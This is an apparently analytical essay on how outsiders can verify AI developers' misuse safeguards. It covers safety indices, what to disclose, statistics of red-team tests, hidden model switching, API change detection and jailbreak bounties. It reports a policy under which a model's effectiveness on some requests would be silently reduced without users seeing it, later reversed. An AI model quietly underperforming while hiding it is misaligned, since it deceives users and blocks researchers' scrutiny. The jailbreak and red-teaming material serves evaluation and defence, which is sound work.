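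The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers newer versions of the frameworks. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and organised it under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the domains they knew best. They could choose how to weight the indicators within a domain, and the institute averaged their grades.

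According to the institute's summary of the frameworks, OpenAI identifies the ways a model could cause severe harm, chooses safeguards for each, and sets out how to measure whether they work well enough. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results, but the company's leadership can overrule it. Google DeepMind tests its safeguards by red-teaming, adds a safety case when a model reaches a critical level of capability, and reviews both before release. Meta says its safeguards must withstand realistic attacks, including further training by users if it releases the model's weights. xAI mentions refusal training and filters but does not connect them to its risk thresholds.

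In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve existing protections against known kinds of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also recommends a higher standard for the industry as a whole, which would require a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, which Anthropic covers in a separate, lesser-known compliance framework. Someone who read only the policy could wrongly conclude that Anthropic had made no plans for cyberattacks.

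Both studies found that developers had weakened earlier promises. Stelling and colleagues point out that without a log that records and explains each change, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible revision from a weakened commitment. The 2026 reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping pledges to pause, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had created a lasting replacement.

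OpenAI's framework also lets the company adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a risky model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, show that the overall risk of severe harm did not rise, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. These conditions limit what OpenAI can change, but an outsider would need to know a good deal about both companies' safeguards to check whether OpenAI had met them.

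### Evidence of outside checks

The 2026 reviewers found that almost no company had a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. They praised OpenAI for its varied external testing, but noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay some of their testers. OpenAI also told the institute that external testing finished only after "some period of broad internal use" of the model. The tests could therefore inform the decision to release the model publicly, but not the earlier decision to let staff use it.

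None of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model that the institute selected. Such a trial compares how well people do a harmful task, or a safe substitute, with and without the model's help. Without one, a developer has to rely on less direct evidence, such as test scores and expert opinion, to estimate how much its model would help an attacker.

The older studies found similar gaps. Bowen and colleagues reported that outside evaluators mostly tested models with the safeguards on, possibly because developers gave them little access to anything else. Only 5 of the 13 companies in the transparency index named the outside parties they had hired to evaluate risks. Internal checks were also rare in the frameworks, and 7 of the 12 developers that Stelling and colleagues studied scored zero for internal audit.

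### Why the same developer gets different marks

Eight companies appear in both the 2026 safety index and the 2025 transparency index. The first three columns of marks come from the safety index, and the last column shows how many of the transparency index's five points for model mitigations each company earned.

| | Overall score (maximum 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Mitigation points, 2025 |
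|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | C+ | 4 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | 4 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | 2 |
| Meta | 1.32 | C- | D+ | 0 |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | D- | F | 0 |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | D- | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | 1 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | 1 |

Meta came fourth in the safety index but earned no mitigation points in the transparency index. The transparency index covered Meta's disclosures about Llama 4, while the safety index gave the company credit for a framework it updated in April 2026, which includes plans for future models. Mistral's single point was for describing how it protects its model from theft, so it does not conflict with the failing grades.

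The safety index has no separate grade for misuse safeguards. Its overall score gives equal weight to six domains, which include topics such as whistleblowing policy and military contracts, so a company could greatly improve its classifiers and see little change in its score.

Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic's framework 34%, while the 2026 reviewers gave Anthropic a B- for safety frameworks. These marks are very different even though the Future of Life Institute took its indicators for this domain from SaferAI. Stelling and colleagues used fixed weights and awarded full marks only for practices modelled on mature, high-risk industries. The 2026 reviewers gave letter grades based on their own judgement of what mattered most.

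They also read later versions of Anthropic's documents, but that probably does not explain the higher mark, since one reviewer thought Anthropic's recent changes had damaged safety frameworks across the industry. Both studies still ranked Anthropic first, so the ranking seems more reliable than either mark. However, the institute also drew on SaferAI's evidence, so the agreement between the studies is weaker confirmation than it looks.

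### Good documents and good safeguards

These studies mostly measure what developers disclose. Suppose one company has a classifier that catches 99% of harmful requests but publishes nothing about it, while another publishes a careful evaluation showing that its classifier catches 40%. Only the second company earns the transparency index's point for publishing an evaluation. This is reasonable for an index of transparency, but it would mislead a reader who used the index to choose the safer product.

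After Wan and colleagues sent companies their initial scores, the companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures. The average total score rose by 9.71 points, and AI21 Labs gained 19. Most of these gains came from better information and required no change to any safeguard.

The Future of Life Institute partly avoids this problem because some of its indicators use benchmarks that test the models themselves. Alibaba did better than reviewers expected on these benchmarks and received a C- for current harms, despite an F for risk assessment. For the rest of its evidence, the institute has to assume that official reports are truthful, and it acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor disclosure from poor practice.

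Summaries can make a company look more secretive than the underlying scores do. The Stanford AI institute's article *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* says xAI and Midjourney share no information about the steps they take to reduce risks. But the full study gives each company two of the five points for mitigations in products and guidance for other developers. The scores also go out of date. xAI's zero for model mitigations is for Grok 3, and by August 2025 the company had published a framework that mentions filters.

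Some developers object to this kind of assessment. Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies, and only 7 agreed to submit reports, down from 14 the year before. One company said it did not consider itself an AI developer. Another said this type of transparency was unsuitable for companies that sell to businesses, but the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell to businesses. A third said its staff were too busy. That complaint has some merit. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, so a low score may partly reflect how much staff time a company was willing or able to commit.

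## Reasons for withholding details, and how far they hold

Some of the gaps in developers' documents are deliberate. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, sixteen companies promised to be open about how they manage the risks of their models, "except insofar as doing so would increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information" out of proportion to the benefit to society. In its safety framework, quoted by Stelling and colleagues, Microsoft promises to publish evaluations "with care taken to minimize information hazards", meaning information that could do harm if it spread. Developers may also withhold details to keep tests from becoming useless or to avoid creating evidence for a lawsuit. Each of these reasons applies only to some kinds of information. For example, a developer may have a good reason to withhold a set of chemistry questions but not an error rate.

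### Secrecy as a defence against attackers

An attacker who can study a classifier in private has a large advantage over one who can only test attacks on the public product, where failed attempts take time and may lead to a ban. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, give an early example. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, and a system for detecting them. After the researchers filtered out the articles the detector caught, the rest were harder to detect unless the detector first trained on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe count this as a reason not to make detection systems freely available.

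*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar view of models that companies use internally. It argues that a general account of how a developer trains a model to behave well will seldom reveal a specific weakness, but that details of a particular classifier or monitor could.

Computer security specialists have long distrusted such arguments. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. Modern encryption follows this principle. The design is public, and security depends on a key, a short secret that the owner can easily replace. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that hiding a good design can make an attack harder, but they object to relying on secrecy because it gives people false confidence and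 keeps away outsiders who would have found the flaws.

*The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) models part of this argument mathematically. In the model, hackers choose which system to examine, and closed systems are harder to examine than open ones. Honest hackers report the flaws they find, while criminals exploit them and usually gain more by doing so. When several hackers examine the same system, each one's chance of finding the flaw first depends on their share of the group's total skill.

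In an invented example, a flaw in a closed system is worth 20 to a criminal and 8 to an honest researcher, and examining the system costs either of them 5. If they are equally skilled and both search, each has an even chance of finding the flaw first. The criminal expects to gain 10, which is more than the cost, and so searches. The researcher expects to gain only 4, and examines an open system instead. Park and Park prove that when enough hackers take part, honest ones are more likely to find the flaw first in an open system than in a closed one, and criminals are less likely to.

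The result supports openness, but it does not show that developers should publish their classifiers. In the model, "open" also covers paying for reports and promising not to sue researchers, and a developer can do both without releasing any code. The model assumes that honest hackers get flaws fixed. Park and Park argue that slow repairs would discourage honest hackers and so strengthen their result. But slow repairs also make it less useful for an honest hacker to find a flaw first, because criminals may find it before it is fixed.

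### Why a classifier differs from a cipher

A classifier's weights and threshold together decide which messages get through, so anyone who has them can predict its mistakes. It has no small secret, like an encryption key, that a developer could protect while publishing the rest. If the weights and threshold leak, the developer has to retrain the classifier, which takes much more work than changing a key.

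Kerckhoffs's principle is still a useful test of a design. A safeguard that stops working once people know roughly how it is built was never very strong. None of the people who attacked Anthropic's 2025 prototype found a universal jailbreak, even though they knew how it worked. That is good evidence that a developer can publish the general design of a classifier without giving up most of its protection.

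Classifiers also fail differently from ordinary software. A software flaw is usually a specific error in the code that a patch can remove completely. A classifier with 95% recall misses one harmful case in 20, often with no identifiable error to fix. Training it to catch one jailbreak may not help it catch close variations, and may also change how it handles harmless requests.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that disclosing software flaws tends to help defenders because patches are often quick to make, complete and easy to distribute. They warn AI researchers not to assume the same of their own field. Their main examples are harms such as faked voices, where people would have to stop trusting a colleague's voice on the telephone. A safeguard on a developer's own servers is easier to fix, because the developer can apply a new classifier to every user at once, though it cannot be sure that the classifier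 fully solves the problem. If the developer has published the model's weights, it cannot force anyone to adopt a fix.

### Disclosing flaws after a delay

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately, gives the company time to fix it, and then publishes. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes such reports to software companies, gives them 120 days. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI's role in finding software flaws, examined 1,417 of the initiative's advisories. The median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Fixes for Google's Chrome browser came faster, with medians of 36 to 45 days in 2026.

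The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues retrains its classifier daily, so retraining is not obviously slower than fixing ordinary software. It is harder to decide when the fix is complete. One workable rule would be to publish the details once new testers have tried and failed to revive the same kind of attack, with a final deadline so that the developer cannot delay forever. If retraining cannot remove a weakness, the developer might have to restrict the product at the deadline, before anyone publishes the details.

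Existing institutions have struggled with a similar case. The security firm Skylight Cyber found a weakness in Cylance's machine-learning malware detector. According to *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), the coordination centre CERT issued a note about it, but the weakness never received a number in the standard public catalogue of software flaws. The paper proposes extending delayed disclosure to any unexpected behavior outside a model's stated purpose and scope. The developer would have to state clearly what the model is for, because otherwise the developer and the researcher may disagree about whether there is a flaw.

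A jailbreak may work on several companies' models, so publishing it after one company has fixed it may leave the others exposed. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 channels for reporting AI flaws. Nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations, but only three accepted anonymous reports. Researchers often had to fill in a separate form for each recipient. Longpre and colleagues built a tool that can send one report to many developers and databases, which would make a shared disclosure deadline more practical.

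### Dangerous data, spoiled tests, trade secrets and legal risk

The case for secrecy is strongest for data that is dangerous in itself. The training data for Anthropic's classifiers includes harmful answers about chemical weapons, and publishing the full set could give readers the instructions that the classifiers are meant to block. Shevlane and Dafoe note that defences against some pathogens are poor, so publishing how to make those pathogens would help attackers much more than defenders. However, this reason applies only to the dangerous material. Anthropic could still publish the list of topics its research classifiers were meant to block, and a developer can release harmless examples and describe how it made the rest.

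Published tests can also lose their value, because developers may train on the questions, either deliberately or by accidentally collecting them from the web. Buckley (2024), in *How the AI Safety Institute is approaching evaluations*, reported for the trade body techUK that the UK institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. Hall and colleagues acknowledge that people can game a metric more easily once they know it, a problem for which they see no good parallel in computer security. But they also point out that outsiders cannot fully understand a system without knowing what its makers optimised.

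A developer can tune its safeguards to a test even if the test is hidden from the public. To prevent this, someone else has to write the test and keep it from the developer. The case for secret questions is therefore much stronger for an outside evaluator's test than for a company's own. Neither the evaluator nor the company has a good reason to hide how many questions there were, who wrote them or how many people checked the grading. Evaluators can also publish old questions after replacing them.

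Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. A company may spend a great deal developing a way to run classifiers cheaply, and competitors could then copy it for free. Yet Anthropic published its own cheaper design, and Hall and colleagues observe that greater openness does not appear to have crippled the security industry. A verifier mostly needs to know how well a safeguard works, and disclosing that reveals much less than disclosing how to build it. If competitors copy a good safeguard, the public benefits, although the company that paid for the research may be less willing to fund more of it.

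Commercial and legal reasons can also overlap. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, notes that companies often call their training data commercially sensitive, while others allege that disclosure would reveal copyrighted material and provide evidence for lawsuits.

The legal argument for withholding details is serious because a developer that has to publish every weakness it finds may test less thoroughly, as Charnock and colleagues warn in their discussion of internal governance. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested safe harbours, which would give some legal protection to those who report risks. They thought that without this protection, companies and others might have strong reasons to suppress what they know. It should not excuse a company that finds a serious weakness and then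 ignores it. Fear of liability is a good reason for confidential reporting and carefully limited legal protection, but it does not justify withholding findings from everyone.

### What each item gives away

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that information helps attackers most when they are skilled enough to use it but could not have found it themselves. By this standard, a finished jailbreak is especially dangerous because people with little skill can copy it, while an overall recall figure gives them almost nothing to use.

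The ratings below are rough judgements that apply this reasoning to safeguards.

| Item | Help to an attacker | Help to a verifier | Widest suitable audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy on what to block | Low in outline, higher in detail | High | Public, without dangerous details |
| Overall recall and false-positive rate | Low | High | Public |
| Test design: size, source of prompts, grading | Low | High | Public |
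| Testers' skill, hours and access | Low | High | Public |
| Error rates for narrow topics | Medium | High | Vetted researchers |
| Threshold | Low alone, high with the classifier's scores | Low alone, high with logs | Auditors |
| Harmful training examples and current test prompts | High | High | Auditors with suitable experts |
| Failures not yet fixed | Very high | High | Auditors, affected developers and governments |
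| Failures after a successful fix | Usually low | High | Public |

The case for publication is clearest for overall error rates. An attacker might learn from them that one request in 20 gets through, but not which one. Publishing the same figures by topic is riskier. If a developer reported 99% recall for biological weapons but 70% for one group of chemicals, attackers would know to concentrate on those chemicals. An auditor also needs the breakdown to find weaknesses, because a good average can hide a serious one.

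Readers need facts about the testers to judge a red-teaming result, and publishing those facts carries even less risk. Attackers gain little from learning that ten specialists spent 400 hours on a system and could see which layer of safeguards blocked them.

A classifier's threshold is uninformative by itself. A classifier that blocks requests scoring above 0.6 may be stricter or more lenient than another with the same threshold, because the two may score the same request differently. The public learns more from the recall and false-positive rate at the chosen threshold. An auditor with access to the logs can use the threshold to check whether the developer quietly relaxed the safeguard after the test.

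Developers should not publish instructions for a jailbreak that still works. They could publish how many serious failures remain unfixed, and how long they have been open, without describing them. A high count may encourage attackers, but it would also show customers that the developer is slow to repair its safeguards. A short delay before publishing the count would reduce the risk of encouraging attackers and preserve most of the benefit to customers.

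### Sharing different details with different people

Graded disclosure gives more sensitive information to smaller audiences. The Seoul commitments include a version of it, since the companies promised to give trusted actors, including their home governments, details they could not make public. Belfield examines how this might work for information that companies hold before they train a model. A company could tell the public whether its cybersecurity is good enough to meet its commitments, and give the government the full list of protective measures. Belfield's list of information to share also includes which outside bodies will test the model, and how much time and support they will get.

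Belfield's approach needs some adjustment for misuse safeguards. A public statement that the safeguards are "sufficient" would not be enough, because that is the claim outsiders want to check. The public should also get the overall error rates, the test design, the known limits and a dated record of important changes.

Vetted researchers could receive error rates by topic, selected test prompts and permission to attack the system without losing their accounts. Auditors would need the evidence behind the published figures, including raw results, training data, threshold changes and unfixed failures. Governments have reason to see the most dangerous material, since they may have classified information about threats and experts who can assess the material. As developers fix failures and retire tests, they can share more of the details with wider audiences.

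When only a small group of outside reviewers can see the details, the public may end up trusting that group instead of the company. The reviewers may depend on the developer for fees and access, or hope to work there later. If they approve a weak safeguard, few other people can see the evidence and correct them. They may also miss weaknesses that a larger and more varied group would find.

Brundage and colleagues respond that companies already share secrets with financial auditors and security testers under controlled terms. They want AI auditors to disclose their financial ties and observe waiting periods before moving between audit and industry jobs. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States, which could, for example, withdraw accreditation. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams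 and colleagues (2026) propose that assessors state whether a developer's redactions affect a report's conclusions.

These measures would make the circle more accountable, but the public would still have to take some findings on trust. Keeping the product open to testing by independent researchers reduces how much the public has to take on trust. If auditors report that a safeguard works well and these researchers repeatedly get past it, the auditors will have to explain the difference.

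## Tests by outsiders on the public product

Anyone with an account can send a model harmful requests and see whether it answers them. These testers have only black-box access, but they choose the questions and face the same safeguards as ordinary customers. CDT and Data & Society, two American nonprofits that commented on draft US government guidance in 2024, recommend testing under the conditions that customers face. They argue that if a developer plans to release a model behind a filter, red teams should attack the model with the filter in place.

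### What a success or a failure proves

A single harmful answer proves that the safeguards have a gap, but it comes from one request on one day from one account, so it doesn't show how often they fail. The tester also has to check that the answer would help an attacker, because a jailbroken model makes more mistakes.

Failed attempts prove much less than successful ones. Suppose a researcher sends 3,000 independent harmful requests and the system blocks all of them. If a share *p* of such requests normally gets through, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^3000. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%, so the 95% upper bound on *p* is about 0.1%. A system at that bound would still let through about 1,000 requests in a million. To lower the bound to one in a million, the researcher would need to send about 3 million requests and have all of them blocked.

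The calculation also assumes that each request is an independent trial. If the researcher wrote 30 requests and reworded each one 100 times, the versions of a request might succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the test has only 30 independent results, and the upper bound rises to almost 10%.

Even a very large test covers only requests like the ones in it, and an attacker will look for others. CDT and Data & Society point out that a red team cannot test a model against a strategy it has not thought of. They recommend including experts on the harm in question, but warn that a team of only specialists in complex cyberattacks might neglect simple phishing.

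### Testers who change course

Skilled testers usually follow up on whatever looks promising rather than work through a fixed list, and they stop when they have found enough. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it violates the assumptions behind standard statistical tests. A tester who repeats an ordinary significance test after every result will eventually appear to find a problem in a system that has none.

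*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) offers a solution based on betting. The tester starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the system performs worse than promised. The odds are set so that the stake does not grow on average if the promise is true. If it reaches 20, the tester can reject the promise with at most a 5% risk of being wrong, however they chose the requests and whenever they stopped.

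For example, suppose a developer promises to block at least 99% of harmful requests on every major topic, and the tester bets that the true figure for some topic is 90%. Each blocked request multiplies the stake by 0.90/0.99, a loss of about 9%. Each harmful answer multiplies it by 0.10/0.01, or 10. Two harmful answers within the first 18 requests take the stake past 20, so even a test this small can refute the developer's promise.

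A system can fail such an audit early, but passing takes longer. The tester has to set a budget in advance, such as 500 requests, and finish searching before starting to collect evidence that the search has failed. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid method can do usefully better, because a tester who has found nothing so far may still find something later.

They tried the method on a language model that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The model agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. An automated tester that adapted to earlier results learned to concentrate on the weak categories and found the problem with fewer notes than testers that followed a fixed plan. In a separate simulation, fixed plans often passed a system that had a serious weakness. The statistics correctly described those audits,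 but a reader could easily have mistaken a pass for proof that the system was robust.

The method's main limitation for misuse safeguards is that it can miss rare weaknesses. The experiments covered only groups that made up at least 5% of all cases. A universal jailbreak might account for a tiny fraction of the requests in any realistic sample, so a system could meet the standard and still offer almost no protection against someone who knows the jailbreak. The method also assumes that a given kind of request has a fixed chance of success, which may change if the developer retrains a classifier during the test.

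### Which layer stopped the request

A tester who measures the leak rate accurately may still not know how much each safeguard contributes. Suppose one model refuses 90% of harmful requests and a classifier stops 95% of the rest. The system leaks 10% × 5%, or 0.5%. Another system also leaks 0.5% if its model refuses only 50% but its classifier stops 99% of the rest. These calculations assume that the two layers act independently, so the classifier catches the same share of requests whether or not the model would have refused them.

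| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Model refuses | 90% | 50% |
| Classifier stops | 95% | 99% |
| Leak rate with both working | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Leak rate if the classifier fails | 10% | 50% |
| Leak rate if refusal training fails | 5% | 1% |

An outsider who sees only whether a harmful answer came back cannot tell these systems apart, although a classifier fault would be five times as damaging in system B. Real layers are also unlikely to be fully independent, because a request that looks innocent enough to get past the classifier may be more likely to get past the model too. This makes it even harder to infer how well each layer works from the total.

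Some products now show testers when a classifier has intervened. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that users see a notice whenever a safeguard moves them to another model, and a label naming the model that answered. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* lists a specific error code that some customers receive when a request looks suspicious. These signals don't show what the model would have done without the classifier. To learn that, a tester needs access to the model with its classifiers switched off.

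### Which model answered

When a system passes blocked requests to a weaker model, outsiders may also be unsure which model they have tested. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how this affected independent tests of Claude Fable 5 in 2026. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, automatically sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and recorded the switch in a separate log rather than in the answer. The API, which lets software access the model, returned a refusal for the same requests unless the tester had turned on the fallback to Opus 4.8.

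A test result can depend heavily on how testers count questions that Fable 5's safeguards block and Opus 4.8 answers instead. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the testing company Vals AI gave Fable 5 a score of 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions, and 55.56% when blocked questions counted as failures. Vals AI was measuring ability, but people testing the safeguards have the same problem. A harmful answer from Opus 4.8 is a failure of Anthropic's product, but it is little evidence of whether an attacker can use the abilities of Fable 5, the stronger model.

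Requests in the same conversation can also affect each other. According to Anthropic's help page, a conversation that has been switched to a weaker model stays there until the user changes it back, and the original request may then trigger the safeguard again. Anthropic says the checks on its Fable models also cover memory, files and web search results. A tester who sends 100 requests in one conversation may therefore learn mostly about the first one flagged. Starting a new conversation for each request, with memory off, would reduce this problem.

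A developer can make a safeguard much harder to detect by not telling users when it is applied. Fable 5's system card said that Anthropic would limit the model's effectiveness on requests aimed at building frontier language models, and that users would not be able to see this. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that critics feared the policy would undermine benchmarking and public-interest research. Anthropic reversed the policy a day after launch, telling Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff", and began openly switching such requests to Opus 4.8. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of restriction entirely.

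The policy targeted model development rather than weapons or cyberattacks, but testers would face the same difficulty in any area, because a deliberately weakened answer looks like an ordinary mistake. The outcry followed a statement in Anthropic's own system card, and black-box tests alone might never have revealed the policy.

### The same model name, a different result

A tester's account can also affect the result. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, it sent suspicious cybersecurity traffic to the older GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that the company often made the decision to switch models for a whole account, and planned to move to checks on individual requests. A tester's early requests could therefore change how the system handled later, unrelated ones. At first, only a test version of OpenAI's command-line tool displayed a notice of the switch, though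 customers could find the name of the responding model in their API logs.

The safeguards a tester encounters can also depend on the tester's account. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* lets verified users do security work that the safeguards might otherwise interrupt. OpenAI's API documentation now says that a model's behaviour depends on the approved organisation and project, and that the same model alias may lead to different models for different customers. It also says that the API and Codex, OpenAI's programming product, have different safeguards. A security researcher with trusted access may therefore encounter weaker safeguards than an attacker with a new account, and a result from the API may not hold for Codex. Testers should report their account type and the product they tested.

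The safeguards can also change without any announcement. Understanding AI's writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after its launch, and the question triggered a switch to a weaker model. By the time he published his article, Fable 5 answered the question normally. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, so they want auditors to combine occasional deep reviews with continuous automated monitoring of how the API behaves.

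Researchers have lowered the cost of such monitoring. Some APIs return log probabilities, numbers that show how likely the model was to choose each possible next token. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent models the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply, and compared the average log probabilities at two different times. They shuffled the two sets of results many times to see how often chance alone would produce as large a difference. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of additional training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, while an earlier method that compares the text of answers would cost $146.

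Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 API endpoints (the addresses customers send requests to) every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, most of them involving models with public weights. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned log probabilities. The method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) does not need them, and it worked on 131 endpoints at about a thirtieth of the cost of alternatives. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses the same family of statistics as Zhou and colleagues' betting method, which lets a monitor check results continuously without creating false alarms.

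These methods can show that a model's output has changed, but not why. They may also miss changes to misuse safeguards. For example, a developer could replace a separate biology classifier without altering the model's response to the letter "x". An outsider could monitor the classifier by sending a fixed set of harmless questions about biology and computer security every day and recording how many it blocked. A sudden change in that number would be good evidence of an update, but it would not show whether the classifier had become better or worse at catching real misuse.

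### Resellers and substituted models

Researchers who test a model's safeguards through another company's service also risk testing a different developer's model by mistake. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 unofficial services that claimed to provide models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, often to people who could not easily buy them directly. Researchers had used these services in 187 academic papers. An audit of three of the services found widespread differences in behaviour from the official products and, at some endpoints, evidence consistent with false claims about the model.

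It is hard to tell from text alone whether a provider has substituted a different model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to distinguish a model's answers from those of a compressed, cheaper version of the same model, and the classifiers did no better than guessing. Asking a model for its name was also unreliable, because the provider can instruct it to give a different one. A dishonest provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

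A developer could use the same trick with safeguards by blocking every request in a public test set and leaving similar requests unprotected. This is another reason for testers to write new requests and keep some private.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a more sensitive way to detect providers that secretly answer only some requests with a cheaper model. The tester runs a copy of the advertised model and calculates how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. Honest providers use different settings, which can make all their answers somewhat more or less surprising, so the method first adjusts for any shift across the whole batch. It then counts the answers that are still very surprising and compares that count with what honest settings would produce.

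When a provider substituted 10% of answers, the method detected it with 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. It wrongly flagged an honest provider at most 6.9% of the time. With 400 requests under controlled settings, it detected one version of an older model from the same family 71% of the time, but it never detected that version at the same substitution rate when the test used providers' default settings and longer answers. The method also needs the advertised model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it to check Claude or GPT-6 Astra.

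Cai and colleagues see more promise in trusted execution environments, secure areas of a computer chip that can provide evidence of which program is running. In principle, a developer could use them to prove that a particular model and classifier had handled a request. This would address the doubts about identity and silent changes without revealing the weights, but only if the developer chose to install the system. Outsiders would still have to test how well the classifier worked.

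### Public challenges and bug bounties

Developers sometimes pay outsiders to attack their safeguards. A bounty gives skilled people a reason to spend days on a problem and explicit permission to do so. None of the roughly 183 active testers in Anthropic's invited 2025 programme found a universal jailbreak. If those testers were a random sample of a larger group with similar skills, the calculation used for blocked requests implies that up to 3/183, or about 1.6%, of that group might still have succeeded with the same effort. That would be about 160 people in a group of 10,000.

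Anthropic opened a later version of the challenge to the public for a week in February 2025. Participants tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The company offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It reported 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and an estimated 3,700 hours of work. Four people passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid a total of $55,000.

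The public challenge took roughly as much effort as the invited programme but had a very different outcome. The two had different questions and rules, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, the public result is a good reason not to assume that a design will keep resisting universal jailbreaks because one programme found none. In May 2025, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks in a new invited programme, which tested the classifiers it was preparing for its ASL-3 protections.

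OpenAI ran biology bounties in 2025 for ChatGPT agent and then GPT-5. Researchers had to apply or receive an invitation. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got answers to all ten of its questions, and $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten using several jailbreaks. Participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement that covered their prompts, the model's answers, their findings and their communications with the company.

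Keeping a working jailbreak confidential is reasonable, especially in biology. But an agreement this broad also prevents participants from saying whether they succeeded, so the public depends on OpenAI to report the outcome. A developer could keep the dangerous details secret and still commit in advance to publishing how many people took part, how many hours they spent, how many attacks succeeded and how long the fixes took.

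The prize rules also affect how much a bounty can show about a safeguard. When only the first universal jailbreak earns the full prize, someone who finds another has less reason to report it. A small prize may attract enthusiasts but not the specialists who could earn more elsewhere. When nobody claims a bounty, the safeguard may be strong, or the people who could have broken it may not have tried.

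### Bans, terms of service and safe harbour

Researchers who test a product without an invitation risk losing access to it, because their requests may look exactly like an attacker's and the developer has good reason to act on such requests. OpenAI may temporarily suspend API customers whose traffic looks suspicious. If the customer has not given each user a separate identifier, the suspension can apply to the whole organisation. One student's tests could therefore cut off a university laboratory, although OpenAI allows appeals.

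Other conditions can deter testing even when nobody faces a ban. To use Fable 5, customers had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests because it did not want to expose its private questions. Keeping the data strengthens one safeguard, because Anthropic can search it for patterns of misuse, but it also makes the product harder for outsiders to test.

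*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that companies make two voluntary commitments. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from legal action if they act in good faith and follow established practices for disclosing security flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect them from losing their accounts. The most important condition is that companies should not judge good faith "at the sole discretion" of their own staff, as Meta and Anthropic did at the time. Otherwise, a company could withdraw protection from a researcher whose findings embarrassed it.

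Developers can fairly object that attackers would also claim to be researchers. A promise never to ban anyone who says they are testing would make account monitoring useless. Researchers could address this by registering their plans with an independent body, such as a university ethics board, before they begin. The developer could still block individual answers and investigate unexpected behaviour, but would need to consult that body before closing the account. This would work best for planned studies and do little for someone who finds a flaw by chance.

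By 2026, developers had adopted parts of this idea. OpenAI's trusted-access programme lets vetted people do security work with fewer interruptions, which removes some of the practical risk. But OpenAI decides who qualifies, the programme covers only cybersecurity, and members must still follow the company's usage policies, so it does not give independent critics general protection. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were still recommending that both policymakers and developers create safe harbours. These would protect researchers and auditors who follow established good practice, without leaving a gap in liability for real harm.

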